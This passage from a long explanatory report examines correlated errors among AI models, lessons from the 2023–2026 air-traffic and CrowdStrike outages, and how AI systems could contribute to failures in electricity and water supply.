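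- Programming: Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 problems. Voting captured about 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have allowed, and only about a quarter when all the versions came from one model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, the unusual inputs for which an operator would most want a second opinion.

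Some of the measured correlation may come from the tests themselves. A tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice question pulls every model towards it, and an error in the answer key makes good models look wrong together. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels for a group of weaker models, the correlation barely changed, but such errors would matter more for models that are wrong only 8 per cent of the time. The studies also disagree about how capability affects correlation. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weak ones in the programming study, but Kim and Goel found the reverse. The values of ρ come from exam questions, code and forecasts, so they may not apply to pump settings or switching orders, but they do make ρ = 0 a poor starting assumption.

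### Which kind of diversity removes which cause

Choosing a second model from a different company did little to make errors more independent in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The strongest models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another model family did not help either, but pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that was quick to give one did. Rewording the prompt helps even less. In the programming study, it had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

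Using a model from a second company does protect against other failures, such as a faulty update. The table lists the main shared causes of failure and what would remove each. The studies above measured only the models' answers, so the entries on hosts and sensors are inferred from how such systems work.

| What two models share | Diversity that removes it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
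| Training data | A model trained on different records, such as plant measurements instead of web text | Conditions that neither set of records contains |
| Architecture and training method | A different kind of model, or conventional software | Mistakes that come from the data or the task |
| Supplier | A second company with its own update schedule | Most shared wrong answers |
| Cloud host | A second host, or a copy on the operator's own machines | All wrong answers; this prevents only outages |
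| Sensors and databases | Separate instruments and separately kept records | Faults in the models themselves |
| A hard or ambiguous task | A clearer specification, which diversity cannot supply | Cases that are difficult for everyone |

The last row explains much of the history. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and mislead different programmers in the same way. Difficulty may not fully explain the correlation among current models, though. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each test pair's difficulty for weaker models, the correlation among the strongest models hardly changed.

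### Checks that work differently

Suppose that an AI assistant recommends opening a breaker to relieve an overloaded line. If the assistant is wrong about which lines connect, a second language model may make the same mistake. A load-flow calculation would not inherit that mistake, because it works from the laws of physics and a map of the network. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes switching plans in a fixed format and existing grid-analysis software verifies them. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) sets a rule that an assistant should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check.

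In *PS-HalluBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 28 of 40 questions about the layout of power networks. Given verified connection data, it answered 39 correctly, including all of the original 28. The test was small, and most questions concerned standard test networks, for which correct data is easy to find. On a real grid, the connection data may be out of date. A calculation that relies on the same wrong data or faulty sensor as the AI model will approve the same bad plan, so it needs some independent measurements.

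Simple rules catch less but are easier to trust. The agent for local grids in *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025) raises an error when a proposed output exceeds a generator's built-in limit. Engineers can test such a rule almost exhaustively, and it applies every time. But it lets through any harmful command that stays within the limits.

A human can notice things these checks don't cover, such as a repair crew still working on the line, and can phone the substation to ask. But people are slow and tend to accept the advice of a machine that is usually right. The best first check on a physical command is therefore usually a calculation or a fixed limit. A second language model is more useful for tasks that no equation covers, such as reading incident reports or ranking counter-terrorism leads. Its agreement with the first model on these tasks should count as weak evidence.

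### What disagreement costs

Diversity used to be expensive mainly because writing N versions of a program cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Much of the remaining cost comes from disagreements between versions, which someone has to settle.

The two-model formula shows the size of that task. With only two possible answers, the models disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens in e1 + e2 − 2P of cases. The last two rows below apply this formula to the average accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured. The "open-weight" models in the study, which anyone can download, were small.

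| Pair of models | Both wrong, per 1,000 decisions | Disagreements, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% error each, independent | 2.5 | 95 |
| 5% error each, ρ = 0.5 | 26 | 48 |
| Two leading models from different companies (11% error each, ρ = 0.42) | 53 | 114 |
| One leading and one open-weight model (11% and 34% error, ρ = 0.07) | 48 | 354 |

Correlated models disagree less, so control room staff may take their agreement as a sign of quality when it partly reflects shared errors. Pairing a leading model with a weak one nearly removes the correlation, but it prevents only about 5 joint errors per 1,000 decisions and adds 240 disagreements. The weak model is wrong in most of those, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. A second model therefore has to be accurate as well as different from the first to be useful. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example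 in which a varied group averaging 72 per cent accuracy answers correctly where a more uniform group averaging 81 per cent fails, but designers can find such combinations only by measuring errors on the actual task.

A third model can break ties, but it cannot help when two of the three make the same mistake. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

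Some older systems switch to a safe state when two programs disagree, without determining which is right. In the control system for the Airbus A310's slats and flaps, two separately written programs ran side by side. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs disagreed. Both designs depend on having a safe state. Avizienis's side in the 1980s dispute argued that a voting system has failed only if it delivers a wrong result, while Knight and Leveson also counted the absence of a result as a failure. The first definition may be good enough for a train that can wait at a red light. On a grid with an overloaded line, waiting can cause a blackout, so the operator has to decide in advance who or what will settle a disagreement, and how quickly.

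## What have failures of shared national systems shown?

Backups gave little protection in three large failures between 2023 and 2026, two in air traffic control and one in security software used around the world. These failures show what happens when many sites depend on one network or one piece of software. Investigators have not attributed any of them to AI. *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that, after the most recent failure, the maker of a new AI tool for American air traffic control denied speculation that its product was involved.

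### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

American air traffic controllers depend on a shared telecommunications network that carries radar data and connects them to the radio antennas that reach aircraft. The contractor L3Harris owns and maintains the network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its users include 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic and pass flights to one another.

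L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with fibre. On 21 October, one of its technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the FAA's preliminary findings about that second visit, which its administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave to Congress. A fault in the main fibre line, which the technician didn't know about, kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals.

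The network was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its older equipment could handle. Some of the traffic came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which had received new equipment about three weeks earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the work in El Dorado appeared to have triggered the trouble there, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres and at several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) reports that the trouble began at 3:36 p.m. and that the FAA halted departures nationwide 18 minutes later.

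Some of the network's radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout the failure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, though the FAA statements reported in the press don't identify which. Controllers and pilots used what still worked to land nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, and military, police and emergency flights continued.

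WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* reports that controllers at times saw intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines. A backup line protects a centre if someone cuts the primary, but it is much less useful when both carry traffic for the same flooded network. At El Dorado, the cascade started on the backup line.

The FAA had already had trouble with a backup that September, when a circuit failed at a regional facility and staff discovered that a construction crew had severed the backup fibre line. Airlines cancelled more than 430 flights, according to Demirjian's *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system*. The reliability formula for two safety devices accounts for this kind of hidden failure.

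In November, the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the trouble began. Airlines took longer to recover because their aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Business Standard reported more than 11,500 flights cancelled or delayed two days later. As a precaution, technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, and the FAA paused new installations. The FAA is also reconsidering whether to work on remote sites during the day.

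The companies and officials still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two router types, made worse by the recent switch to fibre, and has asked the manufacturer for a software change. Duffy told the Senate that the router was not defective and that L3Harris had configured it wrongly, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. These accounts could all be partly right, since the routers might be incompatible only with certain settings and an unstable line. Each party also has an interest in its own account being believed. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide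 ground stop to Senators* (2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation caused a national failure when 68 earlier ones had gone well. Those 68 successes are only limited evidence that the installations were safe. If each had a 4 per cent chance of causing a flood, the chance of 68 successes in a row would still be about one in sixteen. The full programme covers more than 3,600 routers, so at that rate it would cause more than 140 floods.

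### Britain's flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in Britain, uses software to convert incoming flight plans into a form that controllers' computers can read. The software had processed more than 15 million plans before it received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that crossed British airspace. Two navigation points on the route, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, had the same code, DVL.

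The software had to extract the British part of the route, so it looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. The airline's original plan didn't list that point, which the rules allowed. The software then looked for the next point along the route, which was Deauville, but matched Deauville's code to Devils Lake. As a result, the aircraft appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The software couldn't process this route and shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data.

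The backup then took over. It ran the same software, received the same flight plan and shut down too. According to NATS's preliminary report, published the following month, the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

Radar and radio still worked, and the controllers' computers held about four hours of flight plans that the software had already processed. Staff could enter new plans by hand, but so slowly that NATS had to restrict traffic. An independent review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority found that the engineer on call was at home on a public holiday and had to travel to the site to restart the system. More than four hours passed before anyone contacted the manufacturer. The software was back after about six hours, and NATS lifted the restrictions that evening, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers over several days.

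NATS first added a filter to stop any similar flight plan from reaching the software, and the manufacturer then corrected the search. NATS also gave its engineers written instructions for recovering faster if the failure recurred.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, it runs deep inside the operating system and starts when the computer boots. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows customers a small file of new detection rules.

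The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never read it. When a new rule required a specific value, Falcon read past the end of the list in memory and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike had tested the file with an automatic checker, but the checker was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so the file passed. A language model checking another model's work can miss a mistake in the same way. A spare Windows server didn't help if it also ran Falcon and was online to receive the file.

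CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. A machine that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so someone had to start it in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, sometimes after finding an encryption key. The number of Windows machines running Falcon took about ten days to return to roughly its earlier level. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up with the changes.

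Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon itself, but rule files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike added the missing check on the number of values, began releasing rule files in stages, and gave customers more control over them.

### How the three failures compare

| | US ground stop | UK flight plans | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-mode or cascade | A cascade from El Dorado through the network, which then became a common cause of trouble at 17 centres | Common-mode: one input stopped both copies | Common-mode: one file crashed millions of machines, with cascades afterwards in airline schedules |
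| Identical backups | No, but primary and backup lines could both be affected | Yes | Often, where spare machines also ran Falcon |
| Speed of spread | National halt within about half an hour | Under 20 seconds to stop both copies; hours before traffic suffered | 78 minutes of distribution |
| Fallback | Enough radio and radar to land aircraft, but not for normal traffic | Entering plans by hand, at a much lower rate | Varied by organisation, such as paper records in some hospitals |

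The American case is the hardest to classify. Blocking El Dorado and Amarillo stabilised the network, which is good evidence that the trouble spread from those sites. But there is no sign that one regional centre's problems caused the next centre's. All the centres were connected to the same overloaded network, so a centre could have lost radio contact even if its own equipment was working perfectly.

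Isolation worked well in the American case once L3Harris knew what to isolate, but it would have done little for a computer that had already loaded the CrowdStrike file. Different software would have helped more there, and computers running Apple's operating systems or Linux kept working. A separately written backup might also have kept the British system running, because the confusion over DVL came from one particular way of searching a route. The experiments with independently written programs suggest that such a backup would probably, but not certainly, have worked.

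Finding the fault took much of the recovery time in both air traffic failures. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Duffy faulted L3Harris for being slow to locate and contain the problem. NATS's engineers spent hours on restarts before they involved the manufacturer. CrowdStrike found its fault quickly but could not repair millions of machines remotely. An operator needs to plan for both slow diagnosis and slow repair, since a fast diagnosis is of limited use if there are too few people to carry out the repair.

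### What carries over to AI

The lessons about identical backups and about updates apply directly to copies of one AI model. If many operators automatically accept a vendor's new versions, a bad one can reach all of them before any has reported a problem, so staged rollout matters for models as well as for security software.

A long record of success was also weak evidence of reliability in both cases. NATS's software had handled millions of flight plans, and Falcon had handled earlier rules of the same type, but neither had processed the combination that broke it. Trained models probably face more untested combinations, because they accept free text, images and sensor data that no specification fully describes.

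AI differs most from these systems in how hard its faults are to trace. NATS's engineers could feed the Los Angeles flight plan into the software again, watch it fail and find the search that went wrong. Correcting that search fixed the problem for every similar plan. A large AI model's answer comes from billions of numerical weights, and there is usually no single faulty one to correct. Retraining the model may remove the mistake but change its behaviour elsewhere. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input may not produce the same mistake twice. A supplier may also have replaced the model before investigators can test it.

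This difference is one of degree, because the American failure involved ordinary routers and the companies and officials were still arguing about its cause nearly three weeks later. But they could agree on which two sites to disconnect. If an AI model gives bad advice at many sites, no single site is the source, and disconnecting the model leaves every site to work without it.

Staff also noticed all three failures within minutes, because screens went blank, signals came and went, or software stopped. An AI system may instead keep running while giving wrong results, like the credit-scoring model in Shelby's example. Given the flight plan with two DVLs, a language model might have worked out from the rest of the route that the second one was in France, which would have been better than shutting down. It might also have produced a plausible but wrong route and gone on to the next plan. A rule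 that an aircraft must enter British airspace before leaving it would catch some wrong routes, but not those that obeyed it.

Ordinary software can also fail silently. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed false shortfalls in branch accounts for years, and courts convicted hundreds of branch managers partly on its evidence. This failure took far longer to put right than any of the three outages because people trusted the numbers and acted on them. After a silent AI failure, staff would likewise have to find and reverse the decisions the system had influenced, as well as repair or replace the model.

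## What could go wrong when AI runs electricity supply?

There is less time to correct mistakes in electricity supply than in most other services. Grids can store only a little electricity, so power stations have to produce it as customers use it, and a disturbance can spread across a country in seconds.

### What a grid must do, and how fast

The first task is to match supply and demand. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on a 2003 blackout, explains that the frequency of alternating current rises when power stations produce too much and falls when they produce too little. The normal frequency is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. Large deviations can damage turbines, so if the frequency falls very low, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

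A grid must also hold its voltage within limits. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel far on busy lines, so operators need sources of it in every area.

Finally, the grid must survive the sudden loss of any one power station or line. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American rules gave operators at most 30 minutes after such a loss to rearrange the grid so that it could survive another.

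| Task | Time available | What does it now | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a short circuit | Hundredths of a second | Relays at the substation | No |
| Keep generators in step and stop a voltage collapse | Fractions of a second to minutes | Automatic regulators and automatic disconnection of customers | Rarely |
| Match output to demand | Seconds to minutes | Software that adjusts power stations | No, only its settings |
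| Restore N-1 after a loss | Up to 30 minutes | Control room staff | Yes |
| Schedule power stations | Hours to days | Planners with forecasting software | Yes |

AI could take over any of these tasks. Staff can still check each proposal for restoring N-1 and scheduling, and most of the AI tools in use by 2026 support this kind of slow work. For the faster tasks, people can only set rules and limits beforehand. But an AI system that handles only slow tasks can still cause a fast failure. If it schedules tomorrow's power stations with too little reserve, the grid can collapse faster than anyone can react.

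### The silent alarm of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran its control room with conventional, non-AI software installed in 1995. At 2:14 p.m., the program that alerted staff to problems got stuck while processing an alarm. It gave no sign that it had failed, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

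At 2:41 p.m. the server that ran the program failed, and the program moved automatically to a backup server, still stuck. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server, saw that all the expected processes were running and considered the problem solved. The alarms still weren't working, but the technicians didn't ask the control room about them. While both servers were down, paper charts on the wall kept scrolling and drew flat lines at the last value received. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed.

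Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. All three were carrying less than their rated load, one only 44 per cent. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, by NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, calls these common-mode failures because neglected tree-cutting caused all of them. Losing the three lines then overloaded others. A neighbouring utility had phoned about an earlier brief fault on one of the lines, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own screens showed nothing wrong.

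The operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect a problem with their alarms. Another major line disconnected just before 4:06 p.m., and NERC concluded that the installed protection could hardly have stopped the cascade after that. According to The Register (2004), 50 million people lost power.

After the first of these three lines failed, the operators had about an hour to act before it was too late, which is a long time on a power grid. They didn't use that time because nothing checked whether the alarm program was working. A test alarm every few minutes would have exposed the fault. An AI system that monitors a grid needs a similar test of whether it still detects problems, as well as a check that it is running.

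### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Staff had far less time during the blackout in Spain and Portugal. A European panel of 49 experts published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, does not list AI among the causes. An earlier Spanish government report ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

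Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the panel's 472-page report in detail. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left many lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. During the swings, when voltage was low, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power.

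At 12:32 p.m. the voltage began to climb. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so when large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), they also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Over the next 21 seconds, plants producing another 1,655 MW disconnected elsewhere in Spain. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and triggered the next. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe's, and five seconds later its last link to France disconnected. The blackout left more than 50 million people without electricity.

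Operators still had unused equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, but staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. Automatic disconnection of customers worked as intended but didn't help, because engineers had designed it for a shortage of power rather than excess voltage. Some generators also disconnected at voltages the rules required them to tolerate.

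The panel wants transmission companies to operate shunt reactors automatically. This supports automation, though not necessarily AI. A fixed rule that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a limit is fast enough, and engineers can test it.

### How an AI system could cause a blackout

The scenarios in this part are hypothetical, but the two blackouts show that a grid can fail in most of these ways without AI.

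Take a wrong forecast that every region acts on. Suppose that twenty regions each need 5,000 MW and that each region's forecast is typically wrong by 100 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by 100 × √20, or about 450 MW. If all twenty regions use one model and it errs in the same direction everywhere, the total is wrong by 2,000 MW. In general, for N regions with a typical error of σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the typical total error is

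σ√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 it is about 1,450 MW. Separate models would not bring ρ down to zero, because they often rely on the same weather forecast. When actual demand exceeds the forecast, the frequency drops and reserve power stations make up the difference. Customers lose power only if the reserve is too small. The danger is greatest when the same model decides how much reserve to hold, because a model that underestimates its forecast errors will hold too little.

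Many devices can also respond at the same moment. If one program controls 200,000 home batteries and tells them all to charge at 5 kW when the price falls, demand jumps by 1,000 MW at once. The frequency drops, the program detects this and stops all the batteries, and the frequency shoots up. Random delays would smooth this out, but each battery owner gains by acting first. AI outside the grid company's control could also cause sudden swings. The Iberian panel found that some plants changed their output abruptly, and it linked fast changes to market schedules. If many plants used the same AI trading program, they could all react to a price in the same second.

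False or stale measurements can make a correctly designed controller take dangerous actions. Suppose a voltage reading freezes slightly above the limit. The controller connects a reactor to lower the voltage, but the reading doesn't change, so it keeps connecting more until the real voltage is far too low. In 2003, the regional coordinator that should have caught FirstEnergy's problems was using a monitoring tool that didn't receive data on line outages in real time. Checking the age of each measurement catches a frozen reading, but it won't catch a sensor that sends fresh but wrong values.

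Operation outside the training data is harder to guard against. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained on decades of European records would have had no example of it. Engineers could have simulated such a blackout if they had thought of it. The people who designed the emergency plans missed the same possibility, so this weakness isn't unique to AI. But the emergency devices did what their designers expected, even though it didn't help. A trained model in unfamiliar conditions may do something nobody expected, such as disconnecting customers when lightly loaded lines are already pushing the voltage up.

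An optimiser, a program that searches for the best result by some measure, can cause a blackout while it is working well. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW, the N-1 criterion says they should carry no more than 1,000 MW in total, so that either can take over if the other fails. A program that looks for the cheapest supply may treat the other 1,000 MW as unused capacity. If it sends 1,800 MW through them and one line disconnects, the other is 80 per cent over its limit and disconnects too.

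Putting a price on blackouts doesn't reliably stop the program from using the spare capacity kept for line failures. Suppose that using this capacity saves $20,000 an hour and that a line fails once in 10,000 hours. The program will use it if its designers have priced a blackout below $200 million, or if it underestimates how often lines fail, which is easy when failures are rare. A fixed limit on the power flow avoids both problems.

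People also give up safety margins. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, although some generators were allowed to disconnect above that voltage. FirstEnergy lowered its minimum voltage limits around Cleveland and Akron a few years before the 2003 blackout. An AI system could cut margins faster and on every line at once, and the savings would make this seem successful until the first line failed.

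### Tests of AI grid operators

The best-known public tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French transmission company RTE started. Entrants write programs that operate a simulated grid. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that this training can't take place on a physical grid, so everything the program learns depends on the simulator.

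In the 2019 contest, programs ran a small network with 20 lines and 5 generators for several simulated days, in five-minute steps. They changed how lines joined at substations to steer power away from overloaded ones. A program scored zero if the network failed. Otherwise, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), it earned points for spare capacity on every line, and relief for heavily loaded lines counted most. The score rewarded the safety margin directly, which is one answer to the optimiser problem. Several teams produced programs that coped well with the test scenarios.

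In 2020 the network grew to 59 lines and 22 generators. Kelly (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, reports more than 300 participants and describes stress from unpredictable renewable output and sudden line disconnections. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), which describes a later contest, calls the results encouraging. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys the methods and remaining challenges in this research.

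These results show that a program can manage overloads on a simulated grid, but they are weak evidence about how it would handle blackouts like the Iberian one. The simulator calculates a steady-state power flow once every five minutes of simulated time, and the whole Iberian cascade would fit between two of these calculations. A program could therefore win the contest without ever having to handle a fast rise in voltage.

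In the PS-HalluBench test, the language model GPT-5.4 was much less reliable about the layout of a power network when it lacked verified connection data. An operator who gave such a model control would therefore be relying on the network map being up to date, which is least certain during an emergency.

A more convincing test would replay the half hour before the Iberian collapse on a simulator that captures fast voltage changes. Testers could freeze some measurements and compare the AI system with simple automatic reactors. If the reactors did as well, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk of a trained model.

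### The grid and the data centres need each other

AI also affects the grid through the data centres it runs on. Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries and generators when the supply is disturbed. This is sensible for one building, but when dozens do it at once, the grid suddenly has far too much power.

The largest such event on the grid of PJM, which coordinates electricity supply across much of the eastern United States, happened in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. A cable pulled loose on a high-voltage line, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Relays cut off the fault in two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), as they should, but nearly 3,000 MW of data centres still switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the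 voltage, and about a minute later a second group of data centres switched over.

About 3,800 MW of demand left the grid in total, almost 4 per cent of PJM's demand at the time. The first wave looks like a common-mode failure, since one disturbance reached many sites with similar protection. PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage that followed the first, which makes it a cascade, although automatic attempts to reconnect the damaged line had also failed seconds earlier. PJM's balance of supply and demand was back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. Owens notes in an opinion article that PJM reported no effect on reliability.

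A smaller event in July 2024 shows how such a failure can come from two sensible rules. After a fault, breakers automatically reconnect a line several times in case the problem has cleared, and each failed attempt makes the voltage dip again. Equipment in the data centres counted these dips and typically switched to backup power after three in one minute. Power Magazine reports that about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours, because someone had to reconnect each site by hand. According to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), about 60 separate connections were involved. No AI system had to make a bad decision for this to happen, and data centres mining cryptocurrency would have disconnected in the same way.

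An AI system that runs the grid also needs electricity from it, which matters most after a blackout. Operators restart the grid from a few "black-start" generators that need no outside power. They then connect lines and customers little by little, keeping supply and demand balanced in each small section. If the software that guides this work runs in a distant data centre, then the data centre, the telecommunications network and the substation equipment must all have power before the control room can restore the grid. Backup generators at the data centre solve only part of the problem, because the network and substations need power too.

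The Iberian restoration shows where such a chain can break. Voice communications failed at some local grid companies and power stations, although the transmission companies' own systems kept working. Attempts to restart from local generators failed in several Spanish regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Small solar installations that operators couldn't see or control made the restarted sections unstable. An AI system trained on normal operation would face both unfamiliar conditions and missing data.

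The expert panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and communications that can run for at least 24 hours without public networks. Any AI tool used for a restart should therefore run on site with its own power, and staff should be able to restart the grid without it. Cloud-based planning tools, such as those Duke Energy uses for connection studies, aren't needed until power is restored.

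### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In February 2026 the consulting firm Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) gives the example of a model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off power to whole regions. Gartner's analyst expects the cause to be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point rather than an attacker.

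This route to failure is plausible. The CrowdStrike outage showed how far one faulty update can reach, and the Iberian blackout showed how quickly a national grid can collapse. But Gartner's announcement contains no method, data or probability, and refers clients to a fuller report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Gartner counted past incidents, asked experts or simply judged the event likely. Gartner also sells advice to the security managers it is warning.

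Gartner's example assumes that grid operators have handed more control to AI than public evidence supports. Gartner states that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but most known AI tools for grids in 2026 forecast, plan or advise. For the prediction to come true in electricity, a G20 country would have to give an AI system the power to disconnect large areas, with no independent limit on its commands, within about two years. That could happen, and a failure in another sector would also fulfil the prediction. Gartner hasn't said how large or how long an outage would have to be, so people could still disagree in 2029 about whether the prediction was right.

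## What could go wrong when AI runs water and food supply?

Operators have more time to correct a mistake in water or food supply than in electricity supply, because water and food are easier to store. A water tower may hold a day or two of supply, and shops and warehouses hold food for days or weeks. But these stocks help only if they are safe to consume and staff know how much is left, and a faulty AI system can undermine either condition.

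### From the river to the tap

A typical treatment plant takes water from a river, lake or well. Chemicals make fine dirt clump together and sink, filters catch most of what remains, and a disinfectant such as chlorine kills microbes. Pumps then lift the clean water into towers or hilltop tanks, and its weight creates the pressure that carries it to the taps. The pressure also keeps the water clean, because all pipe networks leak. While the pressure is high, water leaks out, but if the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in, so utilities tell customers to boil their water after a loss of pressure.

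Adding too little chlorine to drinking water leaves microbes alive, and adding far too much can make people ill. Errors in dosing the chemicals that control acidity can also leave water acidic enough to dissolve lead from old pipes.

Automatic controllers, most of them without AI, already do much of the work of running water and food supply. A controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target, adjusts a pump and repeats. Suppose dirt builds up on a chlorine sensor and its readings gradually drift low. The controller adds chlorine until the reading returns to the target, so staff see a normal number on the screen while the real level climbs. They can find the error only with a separate measurement, such as a sample tested by hand.

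If a water tower's level sensor reads too low, the pump keeps running and the tower overflows. If the reading freezes at "full", the pump never starts, and the tower empties while the screen shows plenty of water. An intruder who falsifies readings can cause the same failures and can choose values that look plausible.

A disputed event in Oldsmar, Florida, shows how a person can catch a wrong dose. In February 2021, the water treatment plant's setting for lye, which reduces acidity, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed and quickly changed it back. Officials first blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said that an employee had probably done it by mistake. The operator could catch the change because it was sudden and visible on his screen, unlike the slow drift of a dirty sensor.

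An AI controller might handle sensor drift better than a simple one. It could compare the chlorine reading with the water's temperature, the flow and the amount of chlorine used, and warn staff if the numbers are inconsistent. But if engineers regularly retrain it on recent data, it may learn to treat the drifted readings as normal. And if many utilities use the same AI model with the same brand of sensor, it could misread the same kind of drift at all of them.

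AI can also weaken a water system while it saves money. Pumping uses a lot of electricity, so a program that minimises costs will fill the towers when power is cheap and let them run down when it is expensive. If a tower holds 48 hours of supply and the program lets it fall to 12 before refilling, a pump failure at that point leaves the town with only 12 hours of water. The power-grid optimiser that treats spare line capacity as unused creates the same problem.

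### Small utilities with open doors

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and about 152,000 public systems if places such as schools and campsites are included. Separate control should limit the harm from mistakes, because an error by one town's staff doesn't affect the next town's water, but these systems are weak on security.

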